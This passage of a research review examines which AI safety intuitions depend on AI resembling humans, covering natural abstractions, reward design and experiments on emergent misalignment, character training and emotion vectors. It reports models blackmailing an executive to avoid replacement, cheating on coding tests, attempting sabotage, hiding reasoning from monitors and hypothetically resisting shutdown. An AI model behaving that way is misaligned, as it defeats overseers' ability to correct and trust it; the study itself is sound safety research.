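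The negative result has limits too. The correlation between a visual area's distance from V1 and its best-matching gradient layer was only −0.27 (p = 0.04). The researchers sampled the MEG signal about every 33 milliseconds, which was often enough to show the forward order but could have missed a faster backward sweep. More fundamentally, the gradients come from DINOv3's training objective. If the brain learns with a different objective, its errors would differ from DINOv3's even if it passed them back in the same way.

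The volunteers' visual systems had also finished most of their learning decades before they looked at the photographs. Raugel and colleagues note that fMRI and MEG can't distinguish the layers within the cortex, where forward and backward signals may travel separately, or detect changes at single synapses. They suggest recording inside animals' brains while the animals learn something new, which would be a more direct test.

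## Which safety intuitions depend on human likeness

People predict one another partly by assuming that other minds work like their own. If a colleague can translate a contract from Portuguese, we expect that she can also order lunch in Portuguese. If she hands in a lost wallet, we expect her not to steal from the petty cash. We form many expectations about AI in the same way. Each depends on a particular similarity to people, and a network can resemble people in one respect while differing in another.

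Researchers have argued about these expectations mostly in online essays, using thought experiments and comparisons with evolution or child development. These arguments can't settle how a given system will behave, but they help identify what must be true for an expectation to hold.

### Five intuitions and what they need

| Intuition | Likeness it needs | Likeness that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
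| An AI divides the world into concepts we can recognise | Representation, at the level of detail that matters | Agreement on broad categories |
| It fails where people find things hard | Behaviour, for familiar kinds of task; mechanism, for new ones | Equal accuracy |
| Good conduct in some cases extends to others | Mechanism: one cause behind conduct in all these cases | Good conduct in the cases used for training |
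| Its stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer | Mechanism: a link from the reasoning to the explanation | Fluent, correct explanations |
| The way people acquire values is evidence about AI | Learning rule, along with rewards and experience | Similar behaviour after learning |

If an AI had our concepts, we could instruct and inspect it in familiar terms even if it computed those concepts in an unfamiliar way. But its concepts would have to match ours quite closely. Vision and language networks share our broad categories but differ on details, and an instruction such as "don't mislead anyone" depends on details.

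The intuition about difficulty is less reliable, because what people find hard reflects human limits. We have small working memories and get tired, and we find running easier than programming because evolution had far longer to prepare us for running. Networks have different limits, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways.

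When we judge someone's character, we infer what causes their behaviour. Suppose two shopkeepers always give the right change, one because she is honest and the other because of a security camera. They behave the same way until the camera breaks. Similarly, an AI's good conduct will extend to new cases if whatever produces it also operates in them. That cause needn't be humanlike, but if it isn't, we can't use our experience of people to predict where it will operate.

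A model's stated reasons wouldn't be reliable even if it worked exactly like a person, because people misreport their own thinking, just as one language model misdescribed how it had added two numbers. But if a model can't reach an answer without writing out the steps, those steps are informative no matter how unlike us it is.

### Whether an AI will share our concepts

In a summary of his theory, AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes abstraction as keeping the information about one part of the world that matters "far away". For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer needs only their number, the volume and the temperature to calculate how hard the air pushes on a piston. Wentworth thinks most human concepts work this way. The natural abstraction hypothesis combines this claim with the claim that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts.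 Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a guide to this research, lists the Platonic Representation Hypothesis alongside it.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) set out some of the mathematics in *Natural Abstractions*, including a proof of what Wentworth calls the Telephone theorem, after the children's game of passing on a whispered message. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player gets it wrong 10% of the time. The chance that it is still right after n players is

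½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ

In a game of telephone where each player has a 10% chance of flipping a yes-or-no message, the message has a 90% chance of being correct after one player, 55% after ten and 50.6% after twenty, which is hardly better than a coin toss. But if every player reliably passes on which language the message was in, that fact survives any number of players. The telephone theorem generalises this by showing that, in the long run, any information that still gets through is passed on perfectly. Observers who see only a system's distant effects would therefore have the same few facts to learn.

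But the theorem doesn't show that the surviving facts are few or simple, and Wentworth has conceded that this doesn't follow in general. Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticise the theory's progress and its relevance to AI safety. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) objected to Wentworth that useful abstractions depend on the observer's goals. For example, a being that could track and push individual molecules might have little use for pressure.

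Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes nearly the opposite view. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, describes a powerful AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", with thoughts that wouldn't translate into ours even if we could see them.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth treats this as his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky were right, expressing a human concept in the AI's own terms would take a very long description, so developers would need great precision to instil it. An AI told to protect humans would protect whatever its nearest concept picked out, and might replace us with something that fitted the concept and used fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that case, but he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this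 point at only about 10–20%.

In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap with human concepts about actions, and the least with what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. For example, an AI that never experiences effort may have no concept of "easy to understand", although he thinks this concept might be general enough to appear anyway. He considers both human values and corrigibility (the willingness to be corrected or switched off) heavily reflective.

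This version is easier to reconcile with the evidence from networks. It also limits how reassuring that evidence can be, because the studies mostly use photographs of objects or ordinary sentences and provide little evidence about concepts such as accepting correction.

Other replies to the post point out that an AI could learn reflective concepts as facts about people. A teacher can predict pupils' mistakes better if she knows the right answer. Similarly, a system will predict people better if it represents what they want, including the ideals they fail to live up to. This seems a good answer to the claim that an AI would lack our concepts, but it doesn't show that the AI would use them to decide what to do.

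### Human childhood as evidence

*AGI Ruin* compares training an AI to natural selection, which selected our ancestors on a single measure, how many copies of their genes they passed on. Yet people don't pursue that goal, and they happily use contraception. Yudkowsky infers that training an AI hard on an exact objective won't make that objective the AI's goal.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that AI safety researchers were neglecting a better source of evidence, the way each person acquires values during a lifetime. Evolution produced a learning process with fairly crude rewards, and that process produces the values. No gene specifies a person's own children or friends, but most people come to care about theirs, and wouldn't kill them in exchange for endless pleasure.

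Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in a 2023 objection to *AGI Ruin* that evolution isn't the only known case of values departing from what produced them. In Turner's view, human values also depart from the brain's reward system, and have done so billions of times under slightly different conditions. Turner accepts that a learner needn't want what its training rewards, but suggests, more hopefully, that if crude rewards can lead people to care about real things in the world, developers may not need a perfect objective.

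Critics reply that the mechanisms behind human kindness may not carry over to AI. They argue that people have reasons to cooperate because they are roughly equal in power, and that people often treat animals badly. Defenders answer that parents, pet owners and vegans care about creatures much weaker than themselves. They add that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight led to aircraft that can.

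Defenders also find the variation between people encouraging. Picking the kindest of 1,000 people is weak selection, equivalent to halving a group about ten times. If that is enough to find someone much kinder than average, a process designed to produce kindness might go much further. But those 1,000 people all have human brains, and few have ever held power that nobody could check.

The same problem weakens the appeal to billions of cases. Nearly all people have similar innate rewards and grew up among other people, so the cases are not independent tests of everything that might matter. They show that a human reward system can produce human kindness, but they are much weaker evidence about a learner with other rewards. The analogy with flight depends on knowing the principle, and nobody has yet worked out in detail how people come to care about one another.

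### A brain-like learner without human drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward system, has proposed part of that explanation. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he attributes much of human morality to an innate "Approval Reward". We feel good when someone we are paying attention to seems pleased with us, and bad when they seem displeased. The feeling spreads to situations where we only imagine what a friend or hero would think, which is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. It also helps them stick to long plans. Someone saving for a car enjoys being the kind of person who saves, months before they can buy it.

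An ordinary reward needn't have this effect. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following them, which would give it a reason to cheat when she isn't looking. On this account, the reward in people responds to their own thoughts as well as to what others see, so a dishonest plan can feel bad even if it would succeed. The brain circuit behind Approval Reward is still hypothetical, but the example shows why the intuition about character could be right about people and wrong about a machine.

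According to Byrnes, language models show some of the effects of Approval Reward because they imitate people who have it. Systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) won't have it unless programmers put it into the reward, and nobody knows how to do that. Approval Reward is not part of the design of idealised agents that simply maximise a fixed measure of value.

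*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that competent behaviour comes from reinforcement learning in brains but largely from imitation in language models. Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from systems that learn by reinforcement. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that reward design, continual learning and planning with a learned model of the world would then become central to safety work. Continual learning would undermine much current testing. Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model thousands of times because its weights stay fixed, but a system that kept learning would change slightly with each run.

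"Brain-like" here refers only to how a system learns. An AI could therefore learn more like a brain than today's language models do, yet behave much less like a person because it lacked the drives that make people sociable. Byrnes thinks such a system would be much harder to make safe than most language-model researchers suppose. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because the system's designers could choose its drives. In principle they could choose human ones, which *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats as a possible starting point.

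The forecast puts Byrnes in a small minority. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. But the distinction between learning by imitation and learning from reward matters even if the majority is right, because developers also train language models by reinforcement.

### Knowing what people want

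A pharmacist and a poisoner may know the same things about doses but have different goals. *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect a similar gap between knowledge and goals in AI. If a system wrongly predicts that a bridge will hold, the bridge falls and training corrects the belief. But a system with the goal of building safe bridges and one with the goal of being praised for them may build the same bridges throughout training, so nothing corrects the second system's goal. Yudkowsky expects that as systems become more capable, their knowledge will carry over to new situations better than their good conduct will.

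Developers can penalise bad conduct as well as bad predictions, but only in cases that they think to test and can judge correctly. A false belief can lead to wrong predictions in any situation it bears on, including those that no developer thought to test.

Shared concepts may still make shared goals more likely. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. But a language model learns what honesty means from human text before anyone trains it to be honest, so later training can build on that concept. Carlsmith agrees that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it. Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree less about goals than about concepts, since neither expects current training methods to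 point an AI reliably at a chosen goal.

### Virtues and failings together

Even complete likeness to people would not be wholly reassuring. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. An AI that felt the same way about being switched off or retrained would resist the controls that developers most want it to accept.

The sources of human virtue also have unattractive effects. Byrnes traces status-seeking, blame-avoidance and the shunning of people who break norms to Approval Reward. People driven by approval are only as good as those whose approval they want. Training on human judgements has a related weakness, because human raters make predictable mistakes. *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would also learn these mistakes, and could get higher scores by exploiting them.

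Human societies limit the damage from individual failings partly by giving other people the power to object. Ordinary vanity or ambition might be much more dangerous in a system that no one could overrule. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. It seems right that they could, but a good future would be likely only if their character were better than the human average.

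### Strange but reliable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing what it most wanted would leave nothing we value. Carlsmith finds strange drives plausible but doubts that disaster follows from them alone. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would, but they still recognise most new photographs of cats. Similarly, an AI with odd motives might follow instructions in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or fail there in ways that are peculiar but harmless.

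He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. How much the difference matters depends on how the AI uses the concept. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that

schmonesty = honesty + 0.1 × polish

where ordinary statements have an honesty between 0 and 10 and a polish between −1 and 1. If the AI refuses to make any statement with a schmonesty below 5, it can misjudge only statements with an honesty between 4.9 and 5.1. But if it looks for the statement with the most schmonesty, it may choose one with an honesty of 0 and a polish of 1,000, which scores 100. Carlsmith wants developers to aim for the first kind of AI, which uses its values to rule out actions instead of maximising them.

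If lying would help an AI with some other goal, the AI has a reason to search for lies that a filter against lying would miss. Carlsmith regards this as one of the biggest problems for such designs and stresses that it would arise even if the AI had human concepts. People, for example, can follow a rule against lying and still mislead others with true statements.

An unfamiliar mechanism can also be easier to check than a human one. Some small networks add numbers by rotating them around several circles, which no person does, yet researchers understand these networks in more detail than they understand how people add. No one understands a large language model that well, however. *AGI Ruin* also warns that training a system against a detector that looks inside it for bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts the detector misses. For a similar reason, Carlsmith suggests keeping some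 tests out of training.

The remaining problem with AIs that are unlike us is uncertainty about how they will behave. We have a lot of experience of how honest people behave under pressure, but none of how machines behave when their version of honesty differs from ours. Carlsmith still calls relying on superintelligent systems with alien drives "extremely scary", but he is more hopeful about less powerful systems whose opportunities to do harm people can restrict.

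### Likeness that training can undo

Language models resemble people most obviously in how they talk. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. A model first learns from text to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional ones. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this view, it makes sense to reason about the Assistant's psychology in human terms, and the intuition about character has some basis, because one persona shapes the model's behavior in many situations.

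A persona could be enough for this without any likeness to a brain, but its human qualities are copied, so they survive only if later training rewards them or leaves them alone. Qualities that arose because networks and brains share a task would be better protected if the task had only one good solution, since further training on it would keep the network near that solution.

A model that writes software has been trained on text by many programmers who would be ashamed to fake a test result, and at first it may also avoid faking one. Its developers then reward it whenever its programs pass the tests. If it sometimes fakes a pass and nobody notices, the reward makes faking more likely, and nothing in the reward reverses that change. Better checks would help only against the kinds of cheating they catch.

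Envisioning's *Persona selection model* reports that Marks and colleagues leave open whether their account will still apply as this later training grows. Pessimists think the human-like conduct of language models is superficial or unstable and will break down as the models get more powerful. Byrnes shares their worries about other kinds of AI but says he doesn't know whether they are right about language models.

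## Experiments on whether human concepts and values carry over to AI

Researchers have begun to test some of these intuitions directly. They have compared systems with more and less human-like representations to see whether the more human-like ones learn values faster or are harder to mislead. They have also trained language models on one kind of conduct and checked how the models then behaved in other situations. Again, any human-like result from a language model could also be explained by copying from human text.

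### Learning values from human-like similarities

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a program learns human values more safely when its similarity judgments match people's. Suppose a household robot's owner scolds it for taking a sweet from a shop. The owner would like it to conclude that it shouldn't take coins either, without having to take some first. Whether it does depends on how similar the two acts are in its representation.

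They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 scored the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. The learner was a simple program with a fixed table of similarities, which came from one of 20 language models. It predicted the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. In the simplest case, where the actions it already knows are unrelated to each other,

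predicted score = Σᵢ (similarity to action i × score of action i)

Suppose taking a sweet scored 10 and helping a neighbour scored 90. If taking a coin has a similarity of 0.8 to taking a sweet and 0.1 to helping a neighbour, its predicted score is 17, and the robot will avoid it. If the two similarities are swapped, the predicted score is 73, and the robot may well take the coin.

The program made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received people's score, with a little noise, after each one. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The table gives the correlation between how well a language model's similarities matched people's and the average score of the actions that the program chose:

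| Scale | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Human-like similarities generally helped, except on the difficulty scale, perhaps because difficulty varies too much from person to person, as Wynn and colleagues suspect. They report nearly all the correlations as highly significant, which is possible only if they counted the 100 runs of each language model separately. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.35 could easily arise by chance. The safety results were also more mixed than the averages suggest. On the morality scale, programs with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions (those scoring below 50) while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that these mostly scored just under 50 and that seriously bad actions became rarer.

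Two further tests are more convincing. Gradually mixing people's similarity ratings into each language model's table improved its results. When the program used people's ratings alone to learn morality, it took about 38 bad actions in 1,000, compared with 594 when it treated descriptions of similar length as similar actions.

These results support a modest version of the intuition about shared concepts, that sharing them makes values easier to learn. But people may have rated two thefts as similar partly because both are wrong. If so, the similarity table already contains some of the moral judgements that the program is supposed to learn. The program's only aim was also a high score from people, so it could not understand human values yet pursue something else, the possibility that worries Yudkowsky and Carlsmith. The language models had learned from human text, so copying is enough to explain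 the human-like similarities.

Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models play the game themselves. Most averaged less than one bad action per run, and the correlation with human-like similarity fell to 0.1. The models' developers had already trained them to follow human preferences, so the game was too easy to reveal much.

### Making networks harder to mislead

If slightly altered images mislead vision networks because the networks represent images differently from brains, making networks more brain-like should make them harder to mislead. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues reported that this happened when they put a simulation of the primary visual cortex (V1) in front of a network's first layer. In a later study, they trained networks to recognise objects while also matching recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques. The networks that matched IT better were harder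 to mislead and behaved more like people, but these benefits didn't extend to kinds of object that were missing from the recordings.

Across networks in general, similarity to the brain is only weakly linked to robustness. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked 118 networks from the Brain-Score library with AutoAttack, which combines four ways of finding misleading alterations to an image. The attacks changed each pixel by at most one of its 256 brightness levels. A network's average neural score explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and its average behavioural score explained about 7%. Engineering tests, such as recognising objects in distorted images, explained up to 27%.

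A few tests did much better, including predictions of V1 and V2 responses to textures and a preference for shape over texture. This suggests that particular features matter more than overall likeness, although with 106 tests, some would do well by chance. On many behavioural tests the relationship was reversed, and more human-like networks were easier to mislead when the alterations were larger.

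Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven available networks with a simulated V1 because AutoAttack didn't run on them. Attacks usually follow a network's gradients to find a misleading change. These networks obscure or distort their gradients, so they can seem robust merely because the attack can't find their weak points. Hoak and colleagues therefore suspect that the 2020 result overestimated the benefit. Their objection doesn't apply in the same way to the IT study, which changed the networks' training instead of adding a simulated V1.

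Making networks robust doesn't reliably make them brain-like either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared networks with monkey V4 and IT on how strongly each favoured one category over another for each image. Nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks, and they had become less like the ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a similar argument about how networks sort objects into categories. Images designed using adversarially trained networks are still better at controlling neurons, so the result depends on whether a test measures responses to existing images or the effects of new ones.

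It is also unclear how robust single neurons are. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a way to search for small image changes that disturb individual sites in monkey IT. The conclusion in its title fits the later finding that barely visible changes can drive IT neurons strongly. People's resistance to such changes may therefore come from how the brain combines many neurons, which training a network to match neurons one at a time might not capture.

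These results weaken the intuition that a brain-like system will fail at what people find hard. The networks were trained on images and neural recordings, so human text can't explain the results. But the results aren't evidence of convergence, because any added likeness to inferior temporal (IT) cortex came from training the networks to match it.

### The proposal to learn safety from neuroscience

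Robust vision is one part of a larger programme to make AI safer by studying the brain. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, argue that people are an attractive model for safe AI because they are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without constantly endangering themselves, understand what a speaker means and cooperate. If these abilities depend on the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, neuroscientists may be able to work out how to build them into machines.

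The roadmap evaluates eight approaches. One is to build detailed models of the senses, find out what makes them robust and copy it. Others include fine-tuning AI on brain recordings, inferring the rewards the brain learns from, and simulating whole brains from maps of their wiring. Another is to study the inside of AI systems with neuroscientists' methods, which could help even if those systems work nothing like a brain. Many of the proposals had previously appeared only in white papers, blog posts and short talks.

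One objection to copying human properties in AI is that people aren't safe. They wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. Mineault and colleagues accept this and recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds. This assumes that the good properties can be separated from the bad ones. But understanding other minds also helps in manipulating people, and if Byrnes is right that the same drive for approval produces both honesty and status-seeking, separating those two will be difficult.

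Choosing what to copy also requires knowing which details of the brain matter. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed simulation of the brain is probably many years away and that a simpler model might omit something essential, so they want work at several levels of detail. They also prefer approaches that don't greatly increase what AI can do, since a better account of how brains learn could make AI more powerful without making it safer.

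Results since 2024 give the programme limited support. Hoak and colleagues found only a weak link between brain similarity and robustness, and training vision networks on brain recordings slightly reduced their accuracy. Language models tuned on brain data did somewhat better on language tests. These results all concern perception and language, whereas the roadmap is mainly about future AI systems that act on their own. Its case for those systems depends much more on cooperation and good judgement, and better image recognition is little evidence that brain data would improve either.

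### Narrow training with broad effects

A 2025 experiment tested the intuition about character more directly. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

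In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant supplied the same kind of flawed code. Training on these examples didn't produce the broad change, so the apparent motive behind the code seems to have mattered, not just the flaws in it.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the model. They broke its activity into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did to study addition, and compared the features before and after harmful training. One feature that became more active had previously responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in a retrained model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

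Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why harmful training on a narrow task causes broad but uneven damage. A model's activity on a question before the harmful training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The training also changed the model's activity in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated questions. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce models that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. These results fit the idea that the narrow and broad changes have a common cause, though the overlap in activity was only moderate to high.

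Rewarding a model for cheating could similarly lead to other harmful behavior. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks taken from real training also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage.

These experiments support the intuition that one cause can lie behind conduct in many situations, but it is less clear whether that cause is human-like. If a locksmith secretly fitted faulty locks, we might expect him to cheat on his taxes, but we wouldn't expect him to start recommending the enslavement of humanity. The retrained model is more like a villain in a story. Copying from human writing explains this well, because that writing contains many characters who are bad in several ways at once, and the toxic persona feature responded to such characters. We don't need to suppose that networks and brains arrived independently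 at the same mechanism for character.

### Training on reasons

If bad conduct can spread from a narrow set of examples, good conduct might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model working on its own could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4, measuring the amount in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

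| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation made surprisingly little difference. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. The advice data had about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of dilemmas but worked equally well, even though the person asking for advice faced the dilemma, rather than the AI.

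The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

A low rate of misbehavior on the dilemmas could be misleading. On a separate set of automated audits, the model trained on advice behaved better than those trained on dilemmas like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

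Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The researchers don't claim that it would survive training that rewards cheating, which is the more worrying case.

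The researchers think the original misconduct occurred because safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After the constitution training, models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, so they hadn't fully taken on the intended character.

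This is some of the best evidence that good conduct can extend beyond the cases used in training, but it also shows how easily that can fail. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in the separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets before they found ones that worked more broadly. Developers can't yet assume that a model will generalize a lesson as a well-brought-up child might.

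A model trained to continue human text could learn from explanations because they indicate what sort of character is speaking. An AI that refuses without comment to blackmail someone could be principled, cautious or merely uninterested, while an explanation would narrow the possibilities. Copying human characters therefore explains the advantage of giving reasons at least as well as a human-like way of learning values does.

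### Emotion representations that change behaviour

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether desperate situations can lead Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do things it would otherwise reject, as they sometimes do with people. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with a particular emotion, such as desperation.

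The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for example, the activity associated with fear rose as the dose became dangerous. The arrangement of the vectors also resembled human ratings of emotions. Their main dimension correlated with how pleasant people find each emotion (0.81), and the second with how intense they find it (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because even simple models of word meaning might show a similar structure.

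The more important test was whether changing the activity would change behaviour. The researchers put the model in a story where it was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. They then added or subtracted an emotion vector at 5% of the activity's usual size:

| Change to the model's activity | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
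| Less "calm" | 66% |
| More "calm" or less "desperate" | 0% |

This experiment used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Cheating on impossible programming tasks followed the same pattern, rising from about 5% with desperation strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly increased.

Other emotions also had effects that make sense in human terms. A moderate increase in anger made blackmail more common, but with a large increase the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company, losing its leverage. Reducing nervousness also led to more blackmail, with fewer signs of moral doubt. Making the model more "loving" led it to agree too readily with users' delusions, and making it less loving led to harsher replies.

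Several changes went in the direction expected from the human analogy, which supports using it to anticipate how a model will behave under pressure. The analogy is less reliable for predicting what an observer will notice. When the researchers increased desperation in the programming tasks, the model cheated more often, but its written reasoning could remain calm and methodical. This weakens the assumption that a model's stated reasons reveal what produced its answer.

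The resemblance to human emotion is also limited. A person who has had terrible news stays upset while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one, though the model could still recover the mood from earlier text. The same vectors also represented the emotions of the user and of fictional characters. The model has no body or hormones to sustain a feeling, and the study doesn't address whether the model experiences anything.

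Sofroniew and colleagues think the model largely acquired these representations from human writing, before it learned to act as an assistant. Representing desperation and its usual consequences helps a model predict what a desperate character will do next. Copying from human writing therefore explains both how the emotions are arranged and how they affect behaviour. A vector taken from stories about desperate people may make blackmail more likely because desperate people in stories often do such things.

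That origin doesn't make the effects less real. The researchers suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use, so that a surge in the desperation vector could trigger extra checks. They warn against simply penalising a model for expressing negative emotions, because this might teach it to hide the underlying activity without removing it.
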